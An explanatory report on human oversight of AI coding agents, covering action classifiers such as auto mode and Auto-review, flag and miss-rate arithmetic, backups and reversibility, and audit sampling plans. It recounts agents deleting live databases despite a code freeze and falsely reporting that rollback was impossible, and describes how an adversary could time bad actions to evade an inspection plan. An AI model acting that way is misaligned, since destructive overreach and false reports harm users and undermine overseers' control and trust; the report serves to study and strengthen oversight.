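Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it screens and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. As in auto mode, the agent is informed of a block first and can often find another way without involving the user. Unlike auto mode's classifier, Cursor's can open project files before it decides, which helps when a command's safety depends on what a script contains.

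Cursor built its first tests from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, reduced to 6,122 labelled examples. It then had to invent dangerous cases, because the worst ones rarely occur in normal use. It also ran the same case several times, and when the classifier gave mixed answers, such as allowing a case six times and blocking it four, the policy was usually too vague. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions Auto-review misses, so the 4% and the 7% only measure how much it disrupts work.

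OpenAI's Codex has a feature with the same name. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and blocks network access. Only requests to go beyond the sandbox reach the reviewing model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

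The two companies' block rates are hard to compare because they depend on which actions each company screens. OpenAI's Codex reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed, compared with 4% for Cursor's, but Cursor's article doesn't include the share of all actions it screens. If that share were the same as in OpenAI's example, Cursor would block about 29 actions in 10,000, compared with OpenAI's seven. Even then, a lower rate could reflect fewer false alarms, more misses or a different mix of work. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

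### The arithmetic of flags and misses

The small firm's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, ten of them bad. If auto mode's March error rates applied to it, the screen would flag about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%) and about eight of the ten bad ones (83%). Only about one in six of those 48 flags would be correct, and about two bad actions would get through. If the agent took just one bad action a month, the screen would still raise about 40 false alarms, and only about one flag in 50 would be correct.

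Anthropic published error rates for the first stage of the March design alone and for the full two-stage check. Comparing them shows what the company would have to accept to reduce the misses.

| In a month of 10,000 actions, ten of them bad | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 849 | about 40 |
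| Bad actions flagged | about 9.3 | about 8.3 |
| Bad actions missed | about 0.7 | about 1.7 |

The second stage removes about 809 false alarms a month and lets through about one more bad action. That is probably a good trade for a coding agent whose mistakes the firm can mostly undo, but a much worse one if the extra bad action could be deleting a customer database. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The testers refused few dangerous commands, so it matters a lot that this review is careful.

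False alarms are also less disruptive here than in a system that sends each flag to a person, since the agent usually only has to retry once. If the firm wanted someone to read all 48 blocks afterwards, that person would have two or three to read per working day, which is manageable.

Auto mode returns control to the user after twenty blocks in a session or three in a row. At about 48 flags per 10,000 actions, one very long session would reach twenty blocks roughly every 4,000 actions, mostly through false alarms, so that limit would work rather like a fixed-interval review. If the firm split 10,000 actions into 100 sessions, the average session would have about half a block and the limit would almost never apply. Three blocks in a row is a more informative signal, because unrelated false alarms would very rarely occur consecutively. It more likely means that the agent keeps trying to do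 something the classifier won't allow, or that the classifier lacks some context about the firm's systems.

### What the flags cannot show

A trigger finds only what its designers built it to notice, and people can't tell from its flags alone how much it misses. Suppose the firm reads all 48 flags and confirms that eight are real. Those eight could have come from about ten bad actions if the trigger misses 17% of them, or from about 40 if it misses 80% and let the other 32 through.

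Estimating a miss rate requires a set of bad actions that does not come from the screen. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This is a sensible source, but it leaves out any action that nobody noticed. In the August experiment, people did especially badly on the commands that auto mode missed. If the same is true in ordinary work, the omitted actions are disproportionately ones the classifier would also have missed, and the true miss rate is higher than 17%. Synthetic cases avoid this problem but test only for dangers that somebody thought of.

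A random audit of unflagged actions can catch problems that nobody has noticed or anticipated, but it is slow. Checking 300 of the roughly 9,950 unflagged actions would take the firm five hours at a minute each. It would have only about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the two misses, even if the auditor recognised every bad action on sight. For an even chance, the firm would need to check nearly 3,000 actions.

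The same audit is much better at detecting a screen that has failed badly. If the screen let through 32 bad actions instead of two, 300 random checks would find at least one of them about 62% of the time, and three months of such audits would do so about 95% of the time. So the firm can't use a modest random audit to tell whether its miss rate is 10% or 20%, but it has a decent chance of learning that the screen is missing most bad actions.

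The firm could improve its chance of finding bad actions by auditing actions that the first stage flagged and the second cleared, if its product made both verdicts available. On the March figures, about one in 800 of these would be bad, compared with about one in 6,000 unflagged actions generally. But this audit would miss bad actions that neither stage flagged, so it could only supplement the random audit.

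Better information can also help a screen miss fewer harmful actions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a screen that runs each command in a sandbox, checks the effects and reverses them if it blocks the command. On one set of test tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this screen, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. The screen can't reverse anything that leaves the sandbox, such as an email, so the test version had no network access.

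### Other signals that can start a review

Auto mode, like the two versions of Auto-review, is mainly a trigger based on the type of action, judged against what the user asked for. This kind of trigger has by far the most evidence behind it, although most of that evidence comes from the companies that sell the products. The simplest version is a fixed rule that always requires a person's approval for certain actions, such as any push to live systems. Fixed rules are predictable, and Claude Code users can keep them alongside the classifier, but they cover only the commands that someone thought to list.

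An anomaly trigger responds to unusual behaviour, such as a burst of blocked actions. OpenAI says Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Its reviewer normally denies about 1% of requests, so ten in 50 is 20 times the usual rate. Ordinary false alarms should almost never produce that, which makes it a better anomaly signal than a running total of 20 denials. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives figures for how often such a burst turns out to be a real problem. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's study of sessions with many kinds of flags, which found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in only a few per cent of them. A firm that starts a full re-review at every anomaly would therefore mostly be reviewing agents that had done nothing seriously wrong.

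There is little evidence for limits on cost or duration. *Claude Code as an Autonomous Agent*, an online tutorial, describes settings that cap an agent's turns and spending. People do respond to agents that run too long, since 17% of the interruptions in Anthropic's February study were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A 45-minute limit would disturb few users, since only about one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than that in January 2026. But none of this shows that long or expensive runs contain more bad actions per hour, and a destructive command can finish in a second at almost no cost. These limits are probably most useful against an agent stuck in a loop.

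The agent can also ask for help. In its February study, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that the difference grew as tasks got harder. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to figures from the study cited by Cosmic, a software company. It asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests some ability to recognise when it is unsure.

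Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), so most of these questions were not about safety. Only 11% of the stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and it did not measure how often a question prevented harm. An agent can also ask only about doubts it has. It has no reason to stop if it mistakes a shared database for its own test copy, and if it were deliberately hiding something, it would have a reason to avoid asking.

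The February figures may also be out of date, because auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though it still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. Asking less often fits the feature's purpose, but it could weaken one source of warning just as people stop approving individual actions. Figures on how often Claude asks in auto mode would help show whether that has happened.

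User complaints are the last common trigger. They arrive after the fact, but they are still valuable because a user may know that an action was wrong even if it broke no rule. Some of Anthropic's 52 test cases exist only because somebody objected to what the agent did or tried to do, and Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI tracks how often users override its reviewer. I have found no measurement of how long complaints take to arrive or what share of bad actions they reveal.

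Developers are also likely to complain more about wrongly blocked commands than about harmful ones that went through, because a blocked command holds up their work right away, while a harmful one may stay hidden for weeks. A firm that adjusts its screen mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to get fewer false alarms and more misses.

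## Deleted databases and files, and actions that cannot be undone

Complaints and audits come after the damage is done, so their value depends on whether the firm can still repair it. In the best-known accident with a coding agent, the user nearly gave up on a repair that was available all along.

### Replit's code freeze

Replit is a service on which people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days using Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no setting to enforce the freeze, so it was only an instruction to the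 agent. The agent also had direct access to live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and real use.

During the freeze, the agent got empty results from some database queries and ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later said it had panicked, but a language model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them.

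Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss on 18 July, when he returned to the project. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes a post in which he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database since his last session. The agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved state) was impossible. Both statements were false. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

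Replit then announced that it would give each app separate development and live databases, and keep the agent in the development one by default. It also promised one-click restoration, better access for the agent to Replit's documentation, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Of these changes, separating the databases would most clearly have prevented the deletion. The planning mode lets users talk to the agent safely during a freeze, but SaaStr doubts that it enforces the freeze.

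### A deletion in front of the user

DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering, lost its live database in February 2026 while its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was supervising the agent, Claude Code. He describes each step, with approximate times, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using the agent to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a stored record of what exists. The record was still on his old computer, so at about 10 p.m. the agent began building duplicates of systems that were already running. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped the agent.

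The agent started deleting the duplicates while Grigorev copied the old record to the new machine. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked it and replaced the current record with it. The agent then proposed deleting everything Terraform had created. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead. But the record now described the live course platform, so at about 11 p.m. the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' work.

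Grigorev found out almost immediately because the site was down. The automatic backups had disappeared too. He paid for faster support from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Its staff found a copy he could not see, and the database was back about 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) gives a similar account.

Lemkin probably noticed the loss within hours, and Grigorev within minutes. Both got their data back about a day later because a copy had survived. Without a copy, even noticing within minutes would not have saved the data. Supervision was not enough either, since Grigorev stopped one mistake and then allowed a much worse one that looked reasonable from the command alone.

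### 290 reports of harm to users' files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw with no demonstrated impact. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all of them and reviewed its output.

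User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, for example because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the user approved an uninformative prompt. Six reports have both labels, as might happen when a user gets several unreadable prompts and then turns prompts off.

The two groups need different remedies. In most of the 80 cases nobody looked, which is a familiar result of too many prompts. More frequent review would have helped little in the other 31, because the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

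The model and the software around it also contributed to the harm, so it would be a mistake to blame users for most of it. Zhong and colleagues identified the model as a cause in 168 reports and the software, including its permission rules and sandboxes, in 218. Many reports had more than one cause.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harmful cases were at least partly unrecoverable. Where the timing of discovery was known, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases. If both percentages applied to the same set of cases, users would have noticed the harm immediately but been unable to fully repair it in at least 23% of them. These figures don't give rates for ordinary use, because people report dramatic losses and cannot report harm they never discover. The true share of harm that users notice immediately is therefore probably lower than 83%.

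Lemkin was not the only user to get a false report from an agent. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. A user who wants to know whether a loss is permanent should check the backups directly instead of asking the agent.

### Why reversibility decides when to review

Suppose the small firm's agent deletes 5,000 old customer records in one command. Nobody notices, because the billing system treats a customer with no record as new and sends an invoice at the wrong price. This happens ten times a day. The firm may have backups that let it restore anything deleted in the past 30 days.

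| Time until the firm notices | Wrong invoices | Records lost for good, with the backup | Records lost for good, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 7 days | 70 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 29 days | 290 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 31 days | 310 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With the backup, the loss grows by ten invoices for each day the problem goes undetected, so a weekly audit that recognises it would limit the loss to 70 invoices. Without the backup, the records are permanently lost within a second. An audit can still stop the wrong invoices and prevent a repeat, but only a check before the command ran, or a technical limit on what the agent can delete, would have saved the records.

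The audit also has to happen before the backup expires. An audit every 30 days would find the deletion just in time. If the firm instead decided at random each morning whether to audit, with the same average gap, the backup would expire before the next audit 36% of the time. Random timing may be better for influencing people, but it needs a maximum gap if the firm relies on it to catch deletions in time.

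Many real deadlines for recovering deleted data are shorter. Replit gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history for a live database, according to its *Data recovery* page. If an unnoticed deletion is equally likely on any day of the month, a monthly audit would find it within those seven days only about 23% of the time.

Two accidents from late 2026 roughly match the table's two backup columns. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes, and Baude recovered them through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware also reported, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, that the producers of a Swedish series had to cut the whole season again from raw footage after an agent deleted the edit, because the backup system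 had failed. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. That may be fair, since people gave the agent access to the production server and were responsible for the backups.

A check before an irreversible action works only if the person or program doing it catches the danger. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so an approval prompt falls far short of making such an action safe. If the agent does not need to delete live data, removing its ability to do so is much more reliable.

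### Making actions reversible

Whether an agent can undo an action depends partly on how people built the systems around it. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses (Euronews, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, 2026). The agent had found an access token, a digital key, on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command to Railway, which hosted the database.

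Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted the same storage through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted it immediately. According to the copy of his post on Readwise, the founder of PocketOS notified Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether the data could be recovered. Railway eventually recovered it, and has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface.

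A delay of this kind is easy to add and is probably the best protection against accidental deletion, but somebody has to check the deletion before the delay ends. With a 48-hour window and a weekly audit, an unnoticed deletion would still be reversible at the audit in only two cases out of seven. A delay is also unwelcome when the deletion is urgent, as when a file of passwords has to be removed from a public website.

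Backups need to be kept where the agent cannot access them. Grigorev had daily backups, and the command that deleted his database deleted them too. He now keeps separate copies, and every night a program restores one and checks that it can read the data. This test is worth copying because the backup systems in several of these accidents did not work as their owners expected.

Version control, which auto mode relies on for most edits inside a project, has similar gaps. Zhong and colleagues point out that it skips files the user has set it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones, and that an agent can delete the stored history. Work the user has not yet saved to that history is also unprotected.

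A system called YoloFS instead gives the agent a working copy of the computer's files and leaves the originals alone until the user accepts the changes. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage stayed in the working copy, where the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. Eleven tasks is a small test, though, and a tired user could still accept harmful changes at the end.

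Narrow permissions limit how much one mistake can destroy. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. A spending cap also limits the damage, though it doesn't make purchases refundable. If the agent can spend $50 a day and somebody checks the bill every week, it can waste at most $350 before anyone looks.

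These measures can greatly reduce the number of actions a reviewer has to approve. If a deletion delay and a separate test database made 60 of the example firm's 80 irreversible actions a month reversible, the reviewer would have about one left to approve each working day and could examine it properly. An audit could cover the other 60 if it took place before the undo period ended.

### Leaks, messages and small steps

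Backups cannot undo a leak of secrets, because outsiders cannot be made to forget what they have read. Such leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. If a password leaks, the firm can change it, so finding the leak quickly still limits the damage. The firm cannot change a customer's medical history, so it has to limit whether the agent can read or send that kind of data, and its rules cannot treat all reading as harmless.

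Sent messages are similar, although a firm can hold outgoing email for an hour before sending it. The delay helps only if somebody checks the outbox for mistakes in that time. For a message to thousands of customers, requiring approval makes more sense.

Some series of steps cannot be undone even though each step can, and these are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent shortens the firm's backups from 30 days to one to save storage, which anyone can change back. A week later it deletes an old table, which seems safe to a reviewer who remembers the 30-day backup. Two days after that, the table cannot be recovered. In Grigorev's accident, too, replacing one record with another did no damage until the agent ran the delete command. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. One defence is to treat any change to backups, deletion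 delays or permissions as irreversible, because other actions depend on them to be safe.

### Action tiers and expiring permissions

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. An agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own, notifies an operator when it takes medium-risk actions, and waits for a person's approval before doing anything high-risk or irreversible. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

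AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is less consistent about where the tiers begin. It suggests a baseline in which even low-risk changes need one reviewer's approval. For a coding agent, that could mean a prompt for every edit, and both documents warn against that many prompts. The example firm would do better to let the agent edit files under version control without approval and require approval only for actions on the live systems.

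The second AWS document also covers standing permissions, which let an agent repeat a type of action without asking once a person has approved it. It recommends limiting each permission to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making it easy to revoke. It says higher-risk actions should either not qualify for standing permission or need fresh confirmation at an interval that AWS leaves each organisation to choose. It advises against open-ended permissions for a whole type of operation, such as the Python rules that many Claude Code users had written.

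Fresh confirmation is a form of re-review, and it works best if the permission expires when nobody renews it. A forgotten renewal then stops the agent from pushing to live systems, and somebody will soon ask why, whereas a forgotten quarterly review leaves the agent with all its permissions. Renewing 12 such permissions quarterly takes about one decision a week, which is few enough to avoid most approval fatigue. The person renewing a permission still needs to know how the agent used it, or they will end up approving renewals out of habit.

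Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) makes similar recommendations in its framework for agentic AI, which the government launched on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether human oversight still works. The audits are arguably more valuable, given how few dangerous commands people stopped in Anthropic's experiment. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, adds that human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task, but Anthropic's data on other companies' software showed human involvement decreasing as tasks became more complex.

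### Disagreement about what is risky

All such tiers assume that people can agree on which actions belong where. Turan's three simulated reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance) often disagreed about whether an action was safe, needed approval or should be blocked. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

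kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three reviewers scored 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate. If chance would produce agreement 40% of the time, for example, a score of 0.52 would mean the reviewers agreed about 71% of the time. The cautious and compliance-minded reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71 on a version of kappa for pairs), but the cautious and pragmatic ones did not (0.42).

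This is a problem for tiers, but 0.52 is not a good estimate of how much people disagree. Turan told the simulated reviewers to have different attitudes to risk and deliberately included many ambiguous actions. Human colleagues who know the same systems might agree more, especially over a normal month of file reads and test runs. But they might also agree less, because a single model played all three reviewers.

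Sorting actions by reversibility should remove some of the disagreement, because whether the firm can restore a deleted table, and for how long, is a question of fact. People still get those facts wrong. Lemkin at first believed his data was unrecoverable when it was not, and Grigorev believed his backups would remain if his database was deleted. A firm can settle many of these questions by deleting a test copy and trying to restore it. Until it has run that test, putting the action in the approval tier is safer.

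## Sampling plans from factories and workplace drug testing

Whatever tiers a firm chooses, its agent will take most actions without a person seeing them. At the example firm, that is over 9,900 of the 10,000 actions a month. The firm can still check a random sample afterwards, and factories and transport regulators have long experience deciding how large such a sample should be.

### What a clean sample shows

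Suppose a share p of the agent's actions is bad, and an auditor picks actions at random. Each pick has a 1 − p chance of being harmless. If the picks are independent, the chance that all n of them are harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of picking at least one bad action is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the fault rate is 1%, an auditor who makes 299 checks has a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. An auditor who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%.

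For other sample sizes, a shortcut is that if n checks find no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This works because when the fault rate p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, called this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of trouble-free operations as proof that a technique is safe. Thirty operations without complications show only that the complication rate is probably below 10%.

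The size of the whole population barely affects what a random sample can show about the problem rate. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week are one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. A random sample of 300 with no problems would put the problem rate below 1% at Anthropic, just as it would at a small firm. But 1% of Anthropic's total is between 500,000 and a million transcripts a week, so a sample of this size takes little work to review and gives only weak assurance.

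Random checks also tend to miss rare faults. If exactly one of the example agent's 10,000 actions is bad, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. If ten are bad, the chance of finding at least one is 26%.

The 95% also depends on the auditor choosing the number of checks in advance. An auditor who restarts the count after each fault will eventually reach 299 clean checks in a row, whatever the fault rate. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured a similar problem by simulating 200 audits of an agent's success rate. They recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed for repeated looks achieved 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

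### When the reviewer misses things

A reviewer with catch rate c finds a bad action only if it is in the sample and the reviewer recognises it. The formula therefore needs p × c in place of p:

1 − (1 − p × c)^n

When the fault rate is 1%, a reviewer who catches 75% of faults needs 398 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 299 for a reviewer who catches every fault. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, needs about 2,200. An auditor with time to read should do better than someone clicking through prompts. The rule of three must also be corrected for the catch rate. After 300 clean checks by a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate, the fault rate could still be about 7%.

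Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this calculation to plan a search through transcripts of AI agents taking tests. Ruling out a flaw rate of 5% or more would take 59 clean transcripts with a perfect reviewer, about 75 with a person who catches 80% of flaws, and about 120 with an AI scanner that catches half. They considered 50% a conservative assumption, but when they measured individual scanners, the catch rate ranged from 93% for one kind of flaw down to 17% for another. At 17%, it would take about 350 clean transcripts.

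That range exposes a weakness in the formula, which assumes that every bad action has the same chance of being recognised. A reviewer with an average catch rate of 75% might spot every dangerous deletion but never notice a subtle data leak, in which case more checks would not find the leaks.

Measuring the catch rate through ordinary sampling is slow. Mohl and colleagues suggest collecting about 100 confirmed flaws, which would mean reading around 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain a flaw. The example firm, with one bad action in 1,000, would have to read everything its agent did for ten months to find that many. Planting known errors, which Reid and colleagues also recommend, is far more practical.

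### Checking important items more often

Financial auditors commonly examine large payments at a higher rate than small ones, because a mistake in a large payment costs more. The example firm could similarly audit all 80 of its irreversible actions and a random 220 of the other 9,920.

Dividing the number of bad actions found by 300 would give a biased estimate of the fault rate, because irreversible actions make up 27% of the sample but only 0.8% of the agent's activity. The standard correction is to weight each checked action by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each irreversible action counts once, because all of them were checked. Each of the other actions checked counts about 45 times, because only 220 of 9,920 were checked.

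Suppose four of the month's ten bad actions are irreversible and the auditor recognises every bad action. The auditor always finds those four. In about seven months out of eight, the 220 other checks include none of the remaining six, so the estimate is four bad actions. In most of the other months they include one, and the estimate rises to 49. The estimates average ten over many months, but a single month's estimate is unreliable. The firm has complete coverage of the irreversible actions, which matter most, but it should combine several months before drawing conclusions about the rest.

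Mohl and colleagues used the same correction. They aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test, then weighted the results to represent the full set. They still struggled to find 100 real flaws, so their estimates of the scanners' catch rates were imprecise.

Ameur and colleagues combine weighting with an AI judge that grades every run. They start with a predicted result for each run and use the human checks to correct it:

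estimate = average of [prediction + (checked / chance of selection) × (human verdict − prediction)]

Here "checked" is 1 if a person examined the run and 0 otherwise. The corrections are small when the predictions are good. The human checks make the estimate right on average even when the predictions are poor, provided that the auditor sets the selection chances in advance and draws at random.

A partly synthetic test with four agents compared the random human audit with the common practice of measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every agent. The common practice misstated one agent's success rate by 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. The audit kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 percentage points.

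The usual correction fails because a judge's accuracy can depend on the work it is grading. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. They did not rerun that analysis, and length may not be the cause, but the difference is still a good reason to have people check plenty of long runs.

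Every action needs some chance of being selected for audit, even if the auditor samples some kinds more heavily than others. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to use confidence scores to review as few AI decisions as possible when the auditor can find an error only by checking. A firm that never audits high-confidence decisions would have no way to learn that the confidence was misplaced.

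### Dodge's plan

A fixed sample can answer a question about last month, but a firm that audits continuously also needs a rule for when to look harder. Harold Dodge, a quality engineer in the Bell Telephone system, published one in 1943 for goods that come off a production line one after another, much as an agent's actions do. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes it in two steps:

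1. Inspectors check every item until i items in a row are good.
2. They then check only a random fraction f of items. As soon as they find a faulty one, they return to step 1.

Inspectors replace any faulty item they find. If a share p of items is faulty and the faults are independent, the average length of each step, counted in items that pass, is

full checking: u = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i)

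sampling: v = 1 / (f × p)

Inspectors check all u items in the first step and a fraction f of the v items in the second. The average share they check is therefore (u + f × v) / (u + v), which simplifies to

f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

The table shows the results for i = 100 and f = 5%.

| Fault rate | Average length of full checking | Average length of sampling | Share of items checked | Fault rate after inspection |
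|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 items | 20,000 items | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 173 items | 2,000 items | 13% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 463 items | 800 items | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 3,358 items | 400 items | 90% | 0.5% |

Output is worst when the fault rate is about 2.5%. At higher rates, inspectors spend so much time on full checking that they remove most of the faults.

The plan combines random review with a trigger. While things go well, inspectors check items chosen at random, so they can find problems that nobody designed a warning signal for. When a person confirms a fault, inspectors raise the checking rate at once, and they lower it only after a run of good items.

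At its usual rate of one bad action in 1,000, the example firm would check about 500 actions a month and return to full checking roughly every two months. It would catch few of the ten bad actions each month, but it would quickly notice a large rise in the rate. If a faulty update raised the rate to 5%, the firm would discover this after 400 actions on average, or a little over a day, and about 20 of those actions would be bad. Full checking would then last for around 3,400 actions, which would take about nine hours to read at ten seconds each.

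That is a lot to ask of a tired reviewer. Poor reviewing does more damage here than in a fixed sample, because the plan sets the share of actions checked using only the faults that reviewers notice. If reviewers catch 13.6% of faults, a true fault rate of 5% looks like 0.7%, and the share checked falls from 90% to about 9%.

The last column of the table also assumes that inspectors remove a fault before it does harm, so for an agent that column applies only to approvals and to audits done within the undo period.

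Dodge also assumed a stable process in which faults occur independently. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that the plan still limits the average fault rate without that assumption, but the limit is higher. Hryniewicz describes the worst case as an "evil demon" that knows which step the inspectors are on and makes only good items during full checking and only bad ones during sampling. With i = 100 and f = 5%, an average of 19 bad items get through in every 120, or about 16%, compared with 1.5% for a stable process. Someone who wanted to exploit the plan would need to know when full checking had ended, so a firm should keep that secret.

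Faults can arrive in bunches even when the average is acceptable. Girshick (1948) made this criticism of a related family of plans in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*. The US Census Bureau used one of these plans to control errors in coding and punching cards. Girshick suggested a strict and a reduced sampling rate for processes that alternate between good and bad periods.

Hryniewicz regards the return to full checking after a single fault as the weakest part of Dodge's original plan, because it keeps changing inspectors' workload. In 1951 Dodge and his colleague Torrey proposed returning to full checking only if a second fault appeared soon after the first. They also proposed a version in which inspectors check the next four items after any fault, to guard against a sudden drop in quality. A firm with an AI agent could use the milder rule for small mistakes and the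 original rule for serious ones.

### Random drug tests for transport workers

US transport regulators require employers to give random drug tests to workers in safety-sensitive jobs. Each year, the regulators set an industry-wide minimum number of tests as a percentage of the workforce. They move this rate between set levels according to the share of tests that come back positive.

According to *Pipeline Safety* (2025), a notice from the federal pipeline regulator PHMSA, the regulator may lower the drug testing rate from 50% to 25% if the industry's positive rate stays below 1% for two years in a row. It must restore the 50% rate if the positive rate is 1% or more in a single year. For alcohol, the threshold for a reduction is 0.5%.

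These are the minimum rates for 2026, from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Random Testing Rates* and the department's *2026 DOT Random Testing Rates Notice* (2026):

| Workers | Drug tests | Alcohol tests |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 25% | 10% |
| Rail: train crews and others in covered service | 25% | 10% |
| Rail: track maintenance | 25% | 10% |
| Rail: mechanical | 50% | 10% |
| Trucking | 50% | 10% |
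| Public transit | 50% | 10% |
| Pipelines | 50% | None required |

The only change from 2025 was for railway mechanical workers, whose alcohol testing rate fell from 25% to 10%. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Drug and Alcohol Testing* (2026), these workers became subject to random tests in 2022, and their alcohol violation rate was below 0.5% in both 2023 and 2024. Their drug positive rate was above 1% in both years, so their drug testing rate stayed at 50%. It makes sense to start new agents at a high review rate too, and lower it when the evidence supports that. Utah's AI prescribing pilot does something similar.

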